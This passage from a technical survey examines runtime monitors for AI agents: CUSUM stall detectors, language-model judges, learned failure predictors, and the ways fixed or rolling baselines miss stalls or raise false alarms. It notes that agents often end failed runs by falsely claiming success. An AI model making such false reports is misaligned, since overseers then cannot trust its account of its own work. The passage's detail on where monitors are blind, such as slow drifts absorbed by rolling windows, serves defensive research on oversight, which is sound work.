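With a 10% budget, an alarm that went off at step 40 caught 24 failures, only six fewer than the full monitor. The full monitor also stayed within its budgets on average on successful runs kept out of the calibration, but it caught one to five percentage points fewer failures in that test. The extra signals seem to help, but much of the monitor's success comes from failing agents working for longer than successful ones.

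The monitor caught 17 of the 28 failures in tasks that involve several applications, and these made up more than half of all the failures it caught. It caught two of nine in the browser and none of the five in the word processor and media player. The failures it missed were typically short runs with little repetition that ended with the agent confidently but falsely claiming success.

Six failed runs reached the limit of 100 steps, and a manual review classified four of them as loops. In three, the agent kept reopening the same spreadsheet wizard about every 15 steps. Kumar and colleagues also tried a rule that flagged repeated sequences of three actions with few new actions in between. Its results matched the manual review on 12 of 15 long runs. The rule could wrongly flag an agent that was formatting table cells one at a time, and it missed agents that rotated through several failed approaches.

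The signs of failure also depended on the agent. A weaker model with 7 billion parameters often failed by looping, and repeated screens and actions were among the best predictors of its failures. Repetition was much less informative for the stronger agent, whose best single predictor of failure was how much text it wrote. A monitor that seems to work well on a small model's loops may therefore do worse on a stronger model.

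### Language-model judges

A common alternative is to have another language model judge each step. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 161 labelled prompts. It detected 55% of failures (95% confidence interval 44–65%) and raised false alarms in 5% of healthy cases.

If the judge reads every step, false alarms at this rate add up over a run, as they do with timeouts. When Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge every step in AFTraj-2K, it raised an alarm in 43% of healthy runs.

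Dubey's judge and monitor had different weaknesses. The judge recognised all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context. The monitor caught all of those corrupted-context cases, although it usually missed corrupted content elsewhere. This suggests using the monitor to decide when to call the judge. In the simulator, this approach detected 82% as many failures as judging every step, with 8% of the calls, assuming the judge would detect 90% of failures with 2% false alarms. With the judge's measured accuracy, it detected only 43% as many.

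A judge can also fail because the transcript doesn't contain the answer, as in Park and Choi's experiment. In the customer-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, success depended on the final state of a database, and a successful run could end with the same polite handover as a failed one. Their judge, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, labeled 99% of the runs as failures, and its stated probabilities were no better than chance at ranking them (AUROC 0.43).

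### Monitors that learn from failures

A monitor can learn to predict failure from past runs whose outcomes are known. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small recurrent network to estimate, after each step, the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps. A language model helps set up the data format beforehand, but the monitor doesn't call one during the run.

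One change-point monitor was evaluated on about 62,000 runs from four benchmarks, with 70% of the runs used for training. With a false-alarm budget of 10%, it caught 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark, and flagged roughly 7–13% of successful runs. In one run, an agent had to restore a customer's picture messaging. It repeated several repairs but never changed the phone's network mode, and gave up at step 20. The monitor had raised an alarm at step 13.

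How early the monitor raises an alarm depends heavily on how far ahead it predicts. On τ²-bench, the version that predicted failure within three steps caught nearly every failed run, but on average only 17% of the run remained at the alarm. The version that predicted failure at any later time caught 88% of failed runs, with 55% of the run remaining. The second version is more useful against stalls because an alarm just before the agent stops prevents very little wasted work.

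*AgentForesight* uses more detailed labels and more computation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on runs labelled with the decisive error. After every step, the model processes the run so far and either lets it continue or identifies the faulty step and the agent responsible. On held-out runs from AFTraj-2K, it located the exact step in 59.5% of failures and flagged 2.4% of healthy runs.

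| Monitor | Learns from | Computation at each step | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey, on AFTraj-2K | Healthy runs | Small predictor | 4.8% | 5% budget |
| Kumar and colleagues | Successful runs | Image encoder and simple statistics | 42% | 6.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | Runs with known outcomes | Small recurrent network | 56–93% | About 7–13% |
| Zhang and colleagues, on AFTraj-2K | Runs with labelled errors | Call to a 7-billion-parameter model | 59.5%, at the exact step | 2.4% |

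The rows are not directly comparable, because the tasks, agents and definitions of a catch differ. Even the two results on AFTraj-2K come from different selections of runs, and Zhang and colleagues trained their model on other runs from the same collection. Still, labels seem to help a great deal when failures are short and give a CUSUM little time to detect them, but someone has to collect failures that resemble future ones. Huang and colleagues tested their monitor only on tasks that also appeared in its training data, and they did not measure how it performs on new agents.

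## Where a fixed baseline of healthy behaviour fails

Most of the monitors described so far compare a run with a fixed baseline of healthy behaviour. In the CUSUM example the baseline is a single number, the share of quiet steps, and in Dubey's monitor it is a predictor trained on healthy runs. Both assume that healthy behaviour is stationary, meaning that its statistics stay the same throughout monitoring. But an agent's healthy behaviour changes from one part of a run to the next, and when someone changes the model or its tools. Even runs chosen as examples of stable behaviour can deteriorate.

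### Healthy runs have phases

*Termination Lag* reports the most detailed measurements. It saved a coding agent's patch (all the agent's code changes so far) after every step, then applied the benchmark's official tests to each distinct version after the run ended. The agent never saw the results, so the tests could not influence its behaviour.

| Model and task set | Median step of first source edit | Median step of first correct patch | Later steps spent on verification | Later steps that edit the source |
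|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 9 | 9 | 55% | 5% |
| Seed-OSS, Pro | 17 | 26 | 50% | 19% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 30 | 30 | 63% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 34 | 34 | 62% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 36 | 38 | 59% | 4% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 45 | 51 | 48% | 6% |

The task sets are three versions of SWE-bench. "Later steps" are those after the first correct patch in successful runs. Verification includes running tests, writing extra ones and building the project.

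Successful runs of Laguna-XS.2 on the Verified set lasted a median of 95 steps. Judging by the medians, the agent read and searched for about 35 steps, had a correct patch almost as soon as it started editing, and then checked its work for more than 50 steps.

The CUSUM in the earlier example raises an alarm after eight quiet steps in a row. In all six settings in *Termination Lag*, the median first edit comes at step 9 or later. A CUSUM that counts source edits would therefore raise an alarm before the first edit in at least half of the runs that went on to reach a correct patch. We infer this from the timing of the edits, because *Termination Lag* did not test a monitor.

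The result would be less extreme if the monitor counted every change in the workspace, because agents also write test scripts and other temporary files. But it would then also count the useless scripts a stalled agent writes.

It's debatable whether the checking at the end is healthy. Strictly speaking, steps taken after the patch is correct are a stall, but the agent can't see the official tests and needs some evidence that it is finished. An alarm at this point does little harm if the response is to submit the patch, but a lot if it is to discard the run.

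Agents outside coding also work in phases. *Timeline-Bench* (2026) sorted every action in 896 runs of video-editing agents into orienting, watching the source material, planning, building, verifying and repairing. The agents write a video file only when building or repairing, so an agent that studies hours of footage before its first render will look idle to a monitor that tracks the output folder.

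### The CUSUM example in a hard phase

In the example, a healthy agent is quiet on 30% of its steps. A quiet step adds 0.98 to the evidence $S$, a durable change subtracts 1.25, and the alarm goes off at 6.9. Now suppose that the agent enters a hard phase in which it is quiet on 60% of its steps, although it is working well. The average step then adds

$$0.6 \times 0.98 - 0.4 \times 1.25 \approx 0.09.$$

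The evidence for a stall now tends to rise even though there is no stall. The monitor raises a false alarm after about 40 steps on average, whereas its designer expected at least 1,000 healthy steps between false alarms. The average is lower than the roughly 80 steps you get by dividing 6.9 by 0.09 because $S$ can't fall below zero.

The evidence neither rises nor falls on average when the quiet rate $q$ satisfies

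$$q \times 0.98 = (1-q) \times 1.25, \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{1.25}{0.98+1.25} \approx 0.56.$$

The monitor treats any long stretch with a quiet rate above 56% as a stall, whether or not the agent is making progress. This same break-even rate also limits which stalls the monitor can reliably catch.

Raising the threshold from 6.9 to 9.2 makes the average time to a false alarm ten times longer in ordinary healthy work, but in the hard phase it only extends that time from about 40 steps to about 60.

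The designer may not notice the problem in the data. If a healthy agent is quiet on 15% of steps for two thirds of a run and on 60% for the remaining third, its overall quiet rate is 30%. A fixed baseline of 30% matches that average but is too high for the longer phase and too low for the shorter one.

A fixed baseline also makes the monitor too lenient in the easier phase. An agent that usually changes something on 85% of its steps has clearly slowed down if it is suddenly quiet on half of them. But a 50% rate of quiet steps is below the break-even rate, so only a chance run of them would raise an alarm.

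Both kinds of error also appear in disease surveillance. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* simulated healthy data with varying parameters and monitored them with a standard CUSUM, which treats the parameters as constant. The intended average run length was 400 observations, but in one scenario the actual average was only 267–296, depending on the size of the change the chart was built to detect. In another scenario, the average was above 400 when the chart was built to detect a small change. These errors are much smaller than the drop from 1,000 to 40 in the agent example, where the healthy rate doubles for a long stretch.

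### Dependence between steps

Phases also make neighbouring steps resemble each other. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) classified each turn as only acting, only observing, or both, then counted the pairs of consecutive turns. Both turns only acted in 11.7% of pairs, and both only observed in 5.8%. If turns were independent, an acting turn would be followed by an observing turn in about 8.2% of pairs (the square root of 11.7% × 5.8%), but the actual share was 4.2%.

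*Taxi* (2026) measured more generally how an agent's next behaviour depends on its current one, using four agents that examined code for security flaws. It sorted their steps into 29 behaviours. Knowing the current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 bits to 3.3, which is roughly equivalent to narrowing 18 equally likely options to 10.

Dependence reduces the amount of information in a run. If the correlation between neighbouring steps is $\rho$ and fades geometrically with distance, the variance of a long average is larger than it would be for independent steps by a factor of about

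$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},$$

as *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) explains. Take the bursty but healthy agent from the section on CUSUM, which is quiet on 30% of its steps and follows one quiet step with another 70% of the time. After a durable change, its next step is quiet only 13% of the time. The correlation is the difference between these two probabilities, 0.57, and the factor is about 3.7. A hundred of its steps therefore reveal about as much about its quiet rate as 27 independent steps would.

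For tests on completed recordings, *Detecting A Single Change-point* shows that multiplying the threshold by the square root of this factor controls false alarms but causes the test to miss more real changes. A CUSUM that runs live needs a larger correction. For the bursty agent, each unit added to the threshold multiplies the average run length by only about 1.3, compared with 2.7 for independent steps. By a rough calculation, the threshold would have to rise from 6.9 to about 16 to restore an average run length of 1,000 steps. The monitor would then take about 30 steps to detect a stall instead of 13.

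Statisticians have known about this effect since at least 1996, when *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* found that the average run length of a chart related to CUSUM falls as positive correlation rises. *The CHEWMA Chart*, a paper on climate monitoring for the conservation of cultural heritage, notes that charts with a memory, including CUSUM and EWMA, are particularly sensitive to such correlation.

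Correcting for bursts with a correlation estimated from past runs does not fix a baseline that is wrong for the current phase. A correlation estimated from whole runs partly reflects the switches between phases, and it would not show that the agent has just entered a long hard phase.

### A baseline from another model

A baseline can also fit one agent well and fail on another. Dubey calibrated the echo-state monitor on runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and used it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The tasks, tools and injected failures were matched, so the model was the main difference.

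| Monitor used on Llama | AUROC | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on Qwen | 0.527 | 75% |
| Calibrated on Llama | 0.885 | not given |

With the Qwen baseline, the monitor flagged three quarters of the healthy runs and ranked failing runs barely better than chance. The score of 0.885 shows that failures on Llama were not inherently hard to detect.

The low AUROC also suggests that a new threshold would not have been enough. If the surprise scores for Llama's runs had all been higher by the same amount, their order, and therefore the AUROC, would have stayed the same. Instead, the monitor lost most of its ability to separate failing runs from healthy ones. A plausible explanation is that the predictor, which was trained on Qwen, predicted Llama's ordinary steps about as poorly as its failures.

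Dubey also moved the baseline from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 3-billion-parameter one. The transferred monitor again performed at about chance, but even after recalibration its AUROC was only 0.556. The failures themselves may have been hard to detect, so the result is weak evidence about transfer.

These are small, older models, and the test covers one monitor and one main pair. But stronger models also have distinct habits. In *Taxi*, Gemini 3 Pro often alternated between locating code and reading code outside the flagged location. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to follow one attempt at error recovery with another. Claude and DeepSeek often consulted a tool with known vulnerability patterns just before reaching a conclusion, which the Gemini models rarely did. A monitor that learned the usual sequence of steps from one of these agents could easily mistake another agent's routine for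 a fault.

### What else can shift the baseline

Dubey concludes that the healthy runs must come from the same conditions as the runs to be monitored, including the temperature, the tools and the typical delays. Other studies suggest a longer list. For example, Fan and colleagues switched individual parts of their coding harness on and off. One part made the model keep a written plan, and another gave it dedicated tools for reading and editing files instead of only a shell.

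| What changes | How healthy behaviour can shift |
|---|---|
| Model version | On SWE-bench Verified, the median first edit came at step 9 with GPT-6 Luna and at step 36 with Laguna-XS.2 |
| Harness | With the same model and tasks, the median context at the last step was 42,900 tokens in OpenHands and 20,500 in mini-SWE-agent |
| Tools | With only a shell, capable models combined several operations in one call |
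| Prompts | Instructions to keep a plan led stronger models to do less redundant checking after an edit |
| Task mix | Laguna-XS.2 needed an average of 1.9 distinct patches to reach a correct one on Python tasks, and 2.8 on tasks in nine languages |
| Temperature | At a higher temperature, healthy steps are harder to predict |
| Computer | The same tool call takes longer on a slower machine |

The problem in the tools row particularly affects a monitor that counts quiet steps. If an agent reads a file, edits it and runs the tests in one shell command, the harness records one step with a durable change. If it uses a separate tool for each action, the harness records one step with a durable change and two quiet steps. The quiet rate rises from 0% to 67% for identical work, above the break-even rate in the example.

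Prompts can also affect different models in opposite ways. Fan and colleagues found that the plan kept weaker models running long enough to attempt an edit, but for stronger models it mainly shortened the checking at the end. A designer therefore can't measure a new prompt's effect on one model and apply the same correction to another.

Some signals depend less on the harness than others. When *Termination Lag* compared the two harnesses on Qwen3-Coder, the median run reached its first correct patch at step 30 in one and step 22 in the other, but the share of the run that came after that patch was almost the same, at 35% and 37%. A monitor can't use this share directly during a run, because calculating it requires knowing when the patch becomes correct and how long the run will last.

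The people running the monitor may not know that anything has changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a provider can replace the underlying model while the prompt and the model's public name stay the same. It advises storing the threshold and the grader's version with each reviewed sample, so that people can later tell a change in the agent from a change in the measurement. Xie adds that users, their requests and the documents an agent can retrieve also change after deployment.

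Healthy behaviour can drift even if nobody changes the system. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that asked each other questions and remembered the answers. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time. The monitor used a single number to track how the group's answers evolved. It learned its limits from rounds 100 to 300, then kept them fixed.

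The group's behaviour later drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms, even though every agent was working correctly and learning new answers as intended. Behaviour in a comparison group that didn't replace old answers settled completely and would have fitted a fixed baseline better, but that group's accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, which is chance level.

This was a simulation of question answering, with no long tasks or stalls. But an agent that keeps notes between runs could cause the same problem. If it learns where to find things in a codebase, it will probably read less before its first edit, and a baseline from its first week will no longer describe its healthy behaviour.

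### When the stable runs also change

To set a false-alarm rate, a designer needs runs in which nothing goes wrong. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) shows how hard these can be to obtain, though it studied dialogues rather than tool-using agents. In each of 100 turns, the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question with an exact answer, such as how many crates were left. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) each went through 30 dialogues. The difficulty of the questions changed at scheduled points in 18 of these and stayed constant in the other 12, which served as stable controls.

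Accuracy was not stable in the controls. When the models were given the full conversation history, their accuracy across all dialogues fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Even in controls with easy questions throughout, it was only 10–14% from turn 21 onwards. Accuracy in the same dialogues was 82–86% when an exact program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, which shows that the models had lost track of the answers even though the questions were no harder.

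When a monitor is calibrated on such controls, collapse becomes part of its baseline for healthy behaviour. Şenol tried to set thresholds that would flag at most 5% of the controls. For monitors that tracked accuracy, no threshold achieved this in most configurations. Monitors that tracked other measures of quality caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

Some of these other measures improved as the models failed. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated replies to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98, while accuracy fell from 61% to 8%. A model that has settled on a wrong inventory can give very consistent answers, so an alarm for erratic behaviour would not go off.

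Şenol then tested monitors on the dialogues with correct summaries, where the collapse did not occur and only the scheduled changes remained. Şenol developed the rules on GPT-4o-mini and froze them before applying them to the other two models.

| Frozen rule | Model | Changes caught within 33 turns | Stable dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on accuracy | Llama-3 70B | 6 of 18 | not given |
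| CUSUM on accuracy | Gemma 3 12B | 1 of 18 | not given |
| Threshold on coherence | Llama-3 70B | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Threshold on coherence | Gemma 3 12B | 16 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

The CUSUM missed most of the changes, and the coherence rule flagged too many stable dialogues. Coherence here means that consecutive steps of the model's reasoning do not contradict each other.

The poor CUSUM results are also partly due to a delay in the monitor. It averaged accuracy over 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some of the changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM without this delay that compared each turn with the first 30 turns of the same dialogue. It caught 14 of 18 changes for Llama and 15 of 18 for Gemma. But its thresholds again came from GPT-4o-mini, and it flagged 3 of Llama's stable dialogues after flagging none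 of GPT-4o-mini's 12. It also needed the correct answers, which a monitor in deployment would not have.

Short runs also make drops in accuracy hard to detect. Suppose a monitor averages 20 independent answers from a model that is normally right 80% of the time. With a single check and a 5% false-alarm rate, accuracy has to fall by 24 percentage points for the monitor to have an 80% chance of catching the drop. If the monitor divides the same 5% among 67 checks, accuracy has to fall by 38 points. The scheduled changes in Şenol's dialogues were 10 to 30 points, so many would have been hard to detect even with a perfectly known baseline.

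Tool-using agents may not collapse in the same way, because they can reread a file or query a database, whereas the models in the dialogues had to work out the current state from the conversation. Those models were also weaker than current ones. But an agent's run can probably also deteriorate while its task stays equally hard, so a constant task does not guarantee a healthy baseline.

For coding agents, designers usually choose successful runs as the baseline of healthy behaviour. *Termination Lag* shows that these runs can contain unhealthy stretches too. In 3% to 31% of runs that reached a correct patch, depending on the setting, the agent later broke the patch and then repaired it. The final result doesn't reveal this, so a monitor trained on successful runs would learn to treat the steps that broke the patch as healthy.

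## Updating the baseline as the agent and its work change

A designer can deal with a shifting baseline in four ways. The monitor can learn a new baseline after each change to the system, compare each step only with similar healthy steps, let the baseline follow recent behaviour, or accept a wider range of behaviour as healthy. These are listed roughly in order of how many stalls the monitor catches late or misses, starting with the fewest.

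### Refitting after a change

The most direct remedy is to collect new healthy runs and refit the monitor whenever the model, prompts or tools change. Dubey's monitor worked again after this was done when it moved from Qwen to Llama. Refitting is quick, but it requires at least 15 healthy runs from the exact deployment conditions, which can take days to collect.

Fifteen runs are also too few for a strict threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among 15 healthy runs, the monitor will flag about 6% of later healthy runs on average. Limiting false alarms to 5% of healthy runs requires at least 19 runs, or 116 with E-valuator's safety margin. A team that completes ten runs a week and edits its prompts every Monday will never collect enough runs to calibrate the monitor. It can instead use repetition rules, which need no baseline.

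Refitting has also helped a different kind of monitor, which checks for signs of misalignment while a model is being fine-tuned (*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, 2026). Without refitting, one version missed every misaligned case on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After the researchers refitted it on that model's data, with the same features and threshold, it missed 16.4%. A simpler linear version missed 34.5% without refitting, so simple monitors may transfer to a new model better than complex ones.

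Not every change requires a refit. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026), which is about requalifying the agent itself, treats checking an agent and leaving it unchanged as a valid outcome. The same could apply to monitors, and a badly outdated baseline is easy to spot. With the Qwen baseline, Dubey's monitor flagged about three-quarters of Llama's healthy runs. A monitor that kept to its 5% false-alarm limit would flag three or more healthy runs out of four only about once in 2,000 sets of four.

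A sudden rise in alarms can also mean that the agent has got worse, so someone has to check whether the flagged runs were healthy. Xie lists recalibration as one response to an alarm, along with human review and suspending a feature, and argues that a lasting change may require rebuilding the old guarantees. Recalibrating automatically would be risky because, if the agent has begun to stall, the refitted monitor will classify stalling as healthy.

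Refitting also does nothing about the phases within a run.

### Comparing like with like

A regression control chart predicts the monitored quantity from another variable and puts its limits around the prediction instead of a constant average. For example, a post office needs more working hours when it handles more mail, so a manager looking for waste should compare the hours worked with the hours that volume of mail normally requires. For an agent, the other variables could be the type of task and the phase of the run.

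Take the healthy agent from the previous section that is quiet on 15% of its steps in ordinary work and on 60% in a hard phase, and assume again that a stalled agent is quiet on 80%. CUSUM can use a separate healthy rate for each phase:

| Phase | Healthy quiet rate | A quiet step adds | A durable change subtracts | Average delay at a threshold of 6.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 15% | 1.67 | 1.45 | about 7 steps |
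| Hard phase | 60% | 0.29 | 0.69 | about 75 steps |

With a single baseline of 30%, the delay was 13 steps, but the monitor raised a false alarm after about 40 steps of a healthy hard phase. With separate baselines, the evidence of a stall falls on average in both phases while the agent is healthy. The monitor catches stalls in ordinary work sooner and is slow only in the hard phase, where a stall looks much like useful work.

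Xie points out that a monitor's calibration may have to account for the users, the system's retrieval sources and the model version, as well as the phase.

The monitor needs to know which phase the agent is in. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, which uses fixed rules to assign each step of a coding agent to a phase such as navigation, reproducing the bug, patching or validation. It flags an agent that stays in one phase for more than a set number of steps. The agent may need a long navigation phase to prepare a fix in several places, so LivePlan gives it advice and lets it continue.

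For the CUSUM above, the phase label would have to come from earlier steps, because a label based on the current step can reveal the outcome being tracked. For example, a step labelled "patching" has almost certainly changed a file.

Labels also don't help much when an agent goes through the right phases but in the wrong place. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran LivePlan on 300 software bugs. The agent failed on 152 of them, and in 35 of those failures no rule fired. Two experts found that in these 35 runs the agent had edited the wrong code, written a faulty fix or repaired only part of the problem. The lost agent from the first section would be similar, since its reading counts as navigation and the monitor treats few changes as normal in that phase.

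In some reading phases, healthy agents change nothing, so a step without changes is not evidence of a stall. The monitor can only compare the length of the phase with its usual length on similar tasks. An agent tracing an unusually hard bug will therefore look just as slow as an agent that is lost.

Separate baselines also need more data, because five task types with four phases each make 20 baselines. A hundred healthy steps are enough to estimate a quiet rate of 60% only to within about 10 percentage points, or nearly 20 if the steps are as dependent on one another as the bursty agent's. If a new agent uses different tools, someone also has to revise the rules that assign its actions to phases.

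### When the mix of tasks changes

A baseline can become outdated because the agent gets different work, even if it handles each kind of task as before. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) describes a monitor for prediction models that separates changes in the inputs from changes in the model's errors on similar inputs. The paper illustrates this with simulated data that can be read as a hospital model's predictions of the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. One part of the monitor tracks only the patients' ages, and the other tracks how unusual the prediction errors are, given the ages.

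If the patients become somewhat younger, the first part detects the shift and the second adapts without raising an alarm, because the original data included plenty of young patients. If a new microbe makes children unusually ill, the second part raises an alarm even though the patients' ages haven't changed. It also raises an alarm if the new patients are much older than any in the original data, because it has no comparable patients to check them against.

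The monitor adapts to new work by giving more weight to past runs that resemble it. Suppose an agent's baseline consists of 80 bug fixes and 20 database migrations, but its new work is half bug fixes and half migrations. Each migration in the baseline should count 2.5 times and each bug fix 0.625 times. If 10 of the migrations and 2 of the bug fixes took more than 200 steps, the weighting raises the share of runs that long from 12% to 26%, which makes a new one less suspicious.

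Prinster and colleagues tested their monitor on prediction models, not on agents. For agents, it would need enough past runs of each type of task, so a new type of task would still require a new baseline.

### Rolling windows

A rolling window estimates the baseline from the most recent observations, so nobody has to label phases or notice that the model has changed. Helm and colleagues tried this on their five simulated agents, whose healthy learning had set off repeated alarms under fixed limits. Their chart raises an alarm when the monitored number at round $t$ falls outside

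$$\hat\mu_t \pm k\,\hat\sigma_t,$$

where $\hat\mu_t$ and $\hat\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation over a reference window, and $k$ sets how strict the chart is. The fixed chart kept its original window throughout, while the adaptive chart used the latest 200 rounds and recalculated its limits every round.

The adaptive limits followed the agents as they learned, so the monitored number stayed largely within them and there were few false alarms. But the chart monitored changes in the agents' answers to a list of questions, not stalls, so the experiment shows only that a rolling window can tolerate healthy learning. Helm and colleagues also calculated the monitored number from the complete recording, including later rounds that a live monitor would not yet have.

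However, a rolling baseline eventually absorbs any lasting change. Helm and colleagues prove that once all the data in the window comes from after the change, the chart raises alarms no more often than it did before the change. They point out that CUSUM has the same problem if its baseline comes from a rolling window. A monitor with a 200-step window therefore has 200 steps to catch a sudden stall before its baseline consists entirely of stalled steps.

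The baseline usually changes slowly enough for a sudden stall to be detected. If the quiet rate jumps from 30% to 80%, an ordinary CUSUM needs 13 steps to raise an alarm, and by then the baseline has risen only to about 33%.

Slow stalls are harder, because an adaptive baseline also absorbs harmful change if it comes gradually enough. Suppose an agent slowly loses track of its task, and its quiet rate rises by 0.001 with every step. The average step in a 200-step window is about 100 steps old, so the baseline is only

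$$100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$$

behind the current rate. If the monitor compares this baseline with the average of the last 20 steps, that average has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

when the quiet rate is near 50%. The gap is within the noise, and it does not grow as the decline continues. After 500 steps, the quiet rate has gone from 30% to 80%, and the monitor has never had a clear reason to raise an alarm. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline of 30% would probably have raised one by the time the rate reached 60%, though it would have done the same in a healthy hard phase.

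One partial solution is to leave a gap between the window and the present. If the window ends 200 steps ago, the baseline is 0.3 behind, which is nearly three standard deviations. But the monitor then takes 200 steps longer to accept a harmless change.

Rolling windows don't handle changes of phase within a run well either. A 200-step window would cover about two of Laguna-XS.2's typical successful runs and average all their phases together. A 20-step window could follow the phases, but a stall would become the baseline within 20 steps. A rolling baseline makes more sense for changes between runs, such as when an agent keeps notes and gradually learns its way around a codebase. The monitor could take its baseline from the last 50 healthy runs and keep it fixed during each new one.

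### Counting hard phases as healthy

The last remedy is to define healthy behaviour as a set of distributions. In the example, the designer could treat any quiet rate up to 60% as healthy, even if the rate changes from step to step. The monitor then needs no phase labels, because both ordinary work and the hard phase fall within the set.

The e-detectors of Shin and colleagues limit false alarms for every distribution in such a set. In one version, the evidence starts at $M_0 = 0$ and follows

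$$M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1} + 1).$$

Here $L_t$ is $0.8/0.6 \approx 1.33$ for a quiet step and $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$ for a step with a durable change. In the earlier betting picture, a new bettor joins with one coin at each step. CUSUM tracks the richest bettor's money, and $M_t$ is the total held by all the bettors.

If the probability of a quiet step is $p$, the bettors' money is multiplied on average by

$$1.33p + 0.5(1-p).$$

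This is 1 when $p$ is 0.6 and less than 1 when $p$ is lower, so no healthy agent gives the bettors an expected profit. After $t$ steps they have brought in $t$ coins, and on average they have at most $t$ coins left. An e-detector is any non-negative process for which this holds under every healthy distribution and every stopping rule $\tau$ that uses only the record so far:

$$E[M_\tau] \le E[\tau].$$

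The false-alarm guarantee then follows as it did for CUSUM. If the alarm goes off when $M_t$ reaches 1,000, a healthy agent takes at least 1,000 steps on average to trigger it.

The steps need not be independent, but the probability of a quiet step must never exceed 60%, whatever happened in earlier steps. The bursty agent breaks this condition because the probability rises to 70% after a quiet step. To cover that agent, the designer would have to raise the limit to 70%.

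A wider definition of healthy makes every stall harder to detect. Using the same approximation as before, with a stalled agent that is quiet on 80% of steps and a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 steps, the delays are:

| Highest quiet rate that counts as healthy | A quiet step adds | Average evidence per stalled step | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.53 | about 13 steps |
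| 50% | 0.47 | 0.19 | about 36 steps |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.09 | about 75 steps |
| 70% | 0.13 | 0.03 | about 270 steps |

Accepting hard phases with a 60% quiet rate therefore raises the average delay from 13 to 75 steps. The longer delay also applies during ordinary work, which separate baselines would avoid. A stalled agent that makes and undoes edits may also keep its quiet rate below 60% and count as healthy.

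A cleverer detector could not avoid this cost. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove that if the average run length must be at least $\gamma$ for every healthy distribution, the delay cannot be much shorter than

$$\frac{\log \gamma}{\text{divergence from the nearest healthy distribution}}$$

when $\gamma$ is large. The nearest healthy distribution here is the one with a 60% quiet rate, and the formula gives the 75 steps in the table. Their proof assumes independent steps before and after the change.

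E-detectors do help with another unknown, which is how stalled agents behave. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so a monitor can combine versions that assume different stalled rates. Shin and colleagues did this with the results of an American basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers. They treated any winning probability up to 49% as the baseline, even if it varied between games because of injuries or form, and looked for a lasting rise to 51% or more. A combination of 69 detectors raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned to the team.

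The guarantee also limits the chance of a false alarm in a single run. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that with a threshold of $b$, the chance of a false alarm before a healthy run ends is at most the average length of healthy runs divided by $b$. If healthy runs average 100 steps, a threshold of 2,000 keeps false alarms to at most 5% of healthy runs, even if a few runs are much longer. With the 60% limit, the average delay at that threshold is about 83 steps, so many stalls would last most of the length of a typical run before the alarm went off.

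The designer still has to choose the limit, and a new model or set of tools can make the old limit wrong. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that recent methods typically still need some separation between normal and changed behaviour, a training period, or other assumptions about how the two differ.

### Adding a fixed check on outcomes

An adaptive baseline can end up counting a stall as normal, so it makes sense to pair it with a fixed check based on what the user needs rather than on how the agent usually behaves.

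Take a database migration of 600 batches that has to finish within 1,000 steps. The agent must move an average of 0.6 batches per step. Suppose that each durable change moves one batch and that the agent slows down as in the rolling-window example, from 0.7 batches per step to 0.2 over 500 steps. After $t$ steps it has moved about

$$0.7t - 0.0005t^2$$

batches. It falls behind schedule at around step 200 and is about 75 batches behind by step 500, although the rolling chart has given no clear warning. A healthy hard phase of 40 steps with a 60% quiet rate would put the agent only 8 batches behind, so the check can allow for it.

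Fixed checks may also keep working when the model changes. Dubey's checks of the reported total and the required tool calls worked on Llama without adjustment. They caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the healthy runs, though there were only 10. Another of Dubey's checks tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and 44% of runs with an injected loop. A loop of valid calls can return valid results, so the 44% probably depends on how Dubey created the loops.

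The two monitors are more informative together than either is alone:

| Adaptive chart | Outcome check | Likely explanation | What to do with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | On track | The agent is working normally | Add the run |
| Alarm | On track | The agent works differently but still makes progress | Add the run after a review |
| No alarm | Behind | A slow decline, or a failure that the chart cannot detect | Leave the run out |
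| Alarm | Behind | A stall or another failure | Leave the run out |

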